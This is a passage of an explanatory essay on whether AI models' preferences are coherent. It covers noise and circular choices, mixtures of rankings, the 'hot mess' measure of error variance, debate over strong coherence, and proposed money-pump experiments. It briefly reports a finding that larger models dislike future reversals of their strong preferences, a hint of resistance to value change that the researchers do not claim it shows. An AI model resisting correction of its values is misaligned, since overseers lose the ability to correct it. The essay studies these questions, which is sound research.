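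Without the assumption of equal noise, a model with a single ranking can break the rule. Suppose a model's values for a canoe, a kite and a mystery box average 2, 1 and 0 across its answers, with standard deviations of 0.5 for the canoe and the kite and 4 for the box. It will choose the canoe over the kite 92 per cent of the time and the kite over the box 60 per cent of the time, but the canoe over the box only 69 per cent of the time. This breaks the rule only because the model is much less sure about the box. The utility functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allow for unequal noise, so breaking the rule doesn't by itself refute them. A circle like the one with the athlete is better evidence against them, because independent noise of any size around a single ranking can't produce a majority for all three choices.

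Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several coherent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Its combined answers can then form a cycle for the same reason the three raters' votes can. Feld and Grofman made a similar suggestion about people who decide by a mental vote. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' answers better than a single ranking did. In the runaway car case, predicting one model's answers took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while predicting another's took one.

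These rankings may not be rival systems of value. One model's answers about city populations took nearly five rankings to explain, but the model was more likely guessing from different clues. The method also did worse with five rankings in trials on simulated data, though it recovered up to four well. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit used only one ranking, although a single ranking with equal noise was generally a poor explanation. Something else must be producing part of the inconsistency, perhaps comparisons that depend on different features in different pairs, as with Byrnes's plates.

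Whether a trader could exploit such a model depends on how long the model keeps to one ranking. Suppose the model draws one of the three raters' rankings at random for every offer. It will accept each swap around the circle two times in three, so a trader who repeats refused offers needs four and a half offers, on average, to complete a round. If the model draws a ranking once and keeps it for the whole conversation, it will always refuse one of the three swaps, so the trader never completes a round.

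### Why size helps on some tests

These results conflict less than they appear to. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 will usually be far apart in a model's ranking, so a small inconsistency won't make the preferences among them circular. A ladder changes an outcome a little at a time, so it detects inconsistencies that a random three would miss. Larger models could easily have become better at keeping distant outcomes in order without getting better at comparing similar ones. This would also fit Buchanan and Foster's finding that the order of preferences among investments was stable but their strength was not.

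Chawla and colleagues tested an even stricter rule, which a model can break without any majority circle. They examined whether one ranking explains a model's answers and didn't set out to measure whether larger models do better.

The studies that compare models of different sizes share a weakness, because the models also differ in age, data and method, and no study follows a single model through its training. More capable models tend to be newer, and in Wang and colleagues' data the rate of circles on Quora questions fell about as strongly with release date as with capability. The cause may have been greater size, better training methods, or developers training newer models to be less sensitive to the order of options. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that training small models to copy large ones could make the small ones more coherent, which might explain why GPT-5.4 Mini beat the standard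 version.

### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "incoherence" for something else. If a model attempts the same problem many times, part of its error is systematic, because it leans towards a particular wrong answer, and part is scatter, because its answers differ from one another. The paper writes this as

error = bias² + variance

and defines a model's error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model with high bias behaves as if it consistently pursued the wrong goal. When variance dominates, the failures look more like industrial accidents.

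In an artificial test environment, variance came to dominate as models grew. The paper connects this with the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023. He suggested that as entities become more intelligent, a single goal describes their behaviour less well.

The main difficulty is that the measure is a share, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable in every way, as in this invented example.

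| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Error from bias | 30 | 2 |
| Error from variance | 10 | 6 |
| Total error | 40 | 8 |
| Share from variance | 25% | 75% |

The large model has less of both kinds of error, but counts as three times as incoherent because variance makes up a larger share of its error. That share is useful for predicting what the remaining failures will be like, but it is weak evidence about whether a trader could exploit the model. A diner who goes round the same circle of toppings every day has no variance, and someone with a thousand different goals is coherent as long as they weigh those goals consistently. Larger models could therefore have a higher share of variance in their errors and still have fewer circular preferences.

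### Whether to expect a single fixed goal

Some writers, including Omohundro, predict much more of advanced AI than an absence of circular preferences. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), the pseudonymous writer DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if it always picks the action with the highest expected value according to a single, fixed utility function. He doubts that deep learning will produce such systems. In his view, intelligent creatures have values that influence decisions in some contexts and not in others, and training strengthens or weakens these influences without merging them into one goal.

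His best evidence is evolution, which selected mammals by a single standard, reproduction, but produced animals that enjoy play and friendship for their own sake. Selection by one standard therefore doesn't have to produce creatures that pursue that standard or any other single goal, and the same could be true of training a system on a single reward. DragonGod calls all this low-confidence speculation and asks people who expect strong coherence to demonstrate systems that become more coherent as they grow or train for longer.

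The studies of stated and revealed preferences partly meet that request, but they measure a weaker property. A model can rank 500 outcomes without cycles and still not choose its actions to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

One commenter on the essay suggests that agents will tend to resolve the conflicts they notice among things they care about, so their values will conflict less often. On this view, they still won't want to become maximisers of a single utility function, because that would mean changing themselves in ways their present values oppose. DragonGod makes a similar point by asking another commenter whether he would take a pill that turned him into a maximiser of one simple utility function. Most people would presumably refuse, even if they would willingly give up circular preferences about pizza.

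Other commenters think this underrates what incoherent agents might build. People are not strongly coherent, but they can design a machine that evaluates plans against a fixed goal, and so could an AI system. DragonGod answers that nobody knows how to design a competent machine like this, because developers produce capable systems by training them rather than building them to a specification. This fairly described the methods available at the time, but it is weaker as a prediction, because a capable AI system might find methods that people haven't.

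Another argument is that training on long tasks should favour agents that stick to a plan, because the longer the task, the more an agent loses by changing its mind. Suppose an AI agent spends ten hours building a database. There are three good designs, and each hour it picks one at random, with equal probability, and rebuilds anything that doesn't match. The chance that it picks the same design all ten times is 1 in 3⁹, or about 1 in 20,000, so it will almost certainly waste work. Developers who reward finished databases will select against this behaviour.

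The agent can solve this problem without settling which design it prefers, by writing down its first choice and reading the note at the start of every hour. The network would still choose differently without the note, but the process that includes both is consistent. The same was true of the diner who followed a permanent rule against completing circles.

This argument is persuasive for consistency within a task but much weaker for consistency across tasks. An agent that builds one client's database for speed and another's for security serves each client consistently, and rewarding it for finished databases would not make it rank speed against security in general. To make it do so, developers would have to give it work in which the two compete, or run it on a single project long enough to include most of the things it might ever have to choose between.

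### Whether a model that loses repairs itself

None of the experiments described above put a model through a cycle of trades that lost it money and then tested whether its preferences had changed. Buchanan and Foster warn that a trader could use a money pump on a model that invests for someone else, and Wang and colleagues list Dutch books among the security risks of unstable preferences. Both teams measure how consistent models are, but neither tests what models do after a loss. Chu and Chu ran roughly this experiment on people in 1990.

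A version for language models would have to distinguish changes produced by training from changes the model makes in response to the loss. If developers trained the model further with the loss as a negative reward, they would expect its preferences to become less circular, because the reward penalises circularity however the model interprets the loss. That result would be useful, particularly if the improvement spread to circular preferences that the training didn't include. But it wouldn't bear on whether an incoherent agent has a reason of its own to become coherent.

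The other possibility, which is closer to Grace's question, is that a model notices the loss during a conversation and revises its choices without further training. The experimenters would need to ask about the same options again in a new conversation, since a model usually starts afresh unless it has kept notes. They would also need a comparison group of models that answered the same questions without losing anything, because people in the 1985 experiment by Berg and colleagues improved with practice alone. Even a clear change would be hard to interpret. Language models learn from text in which people who notice they have contradicted themselves often apologise and correct the mistake, so a model might do the same whether or not the loss mattered to it.

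Mazeika and colleagues found a hint about which preferences a model would most readily give up. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. The larger the model, the more it disliked reversals of its strong preferences relative to reversals of its weak ones. The researchers caution that this doesn't show models resisting changes to their values. But if the answers predict behaviour, a large model should be fairly willing to repair a circle that contains a near-tie, and least willing when it holds every preference in the circle strongly, as the diner does.
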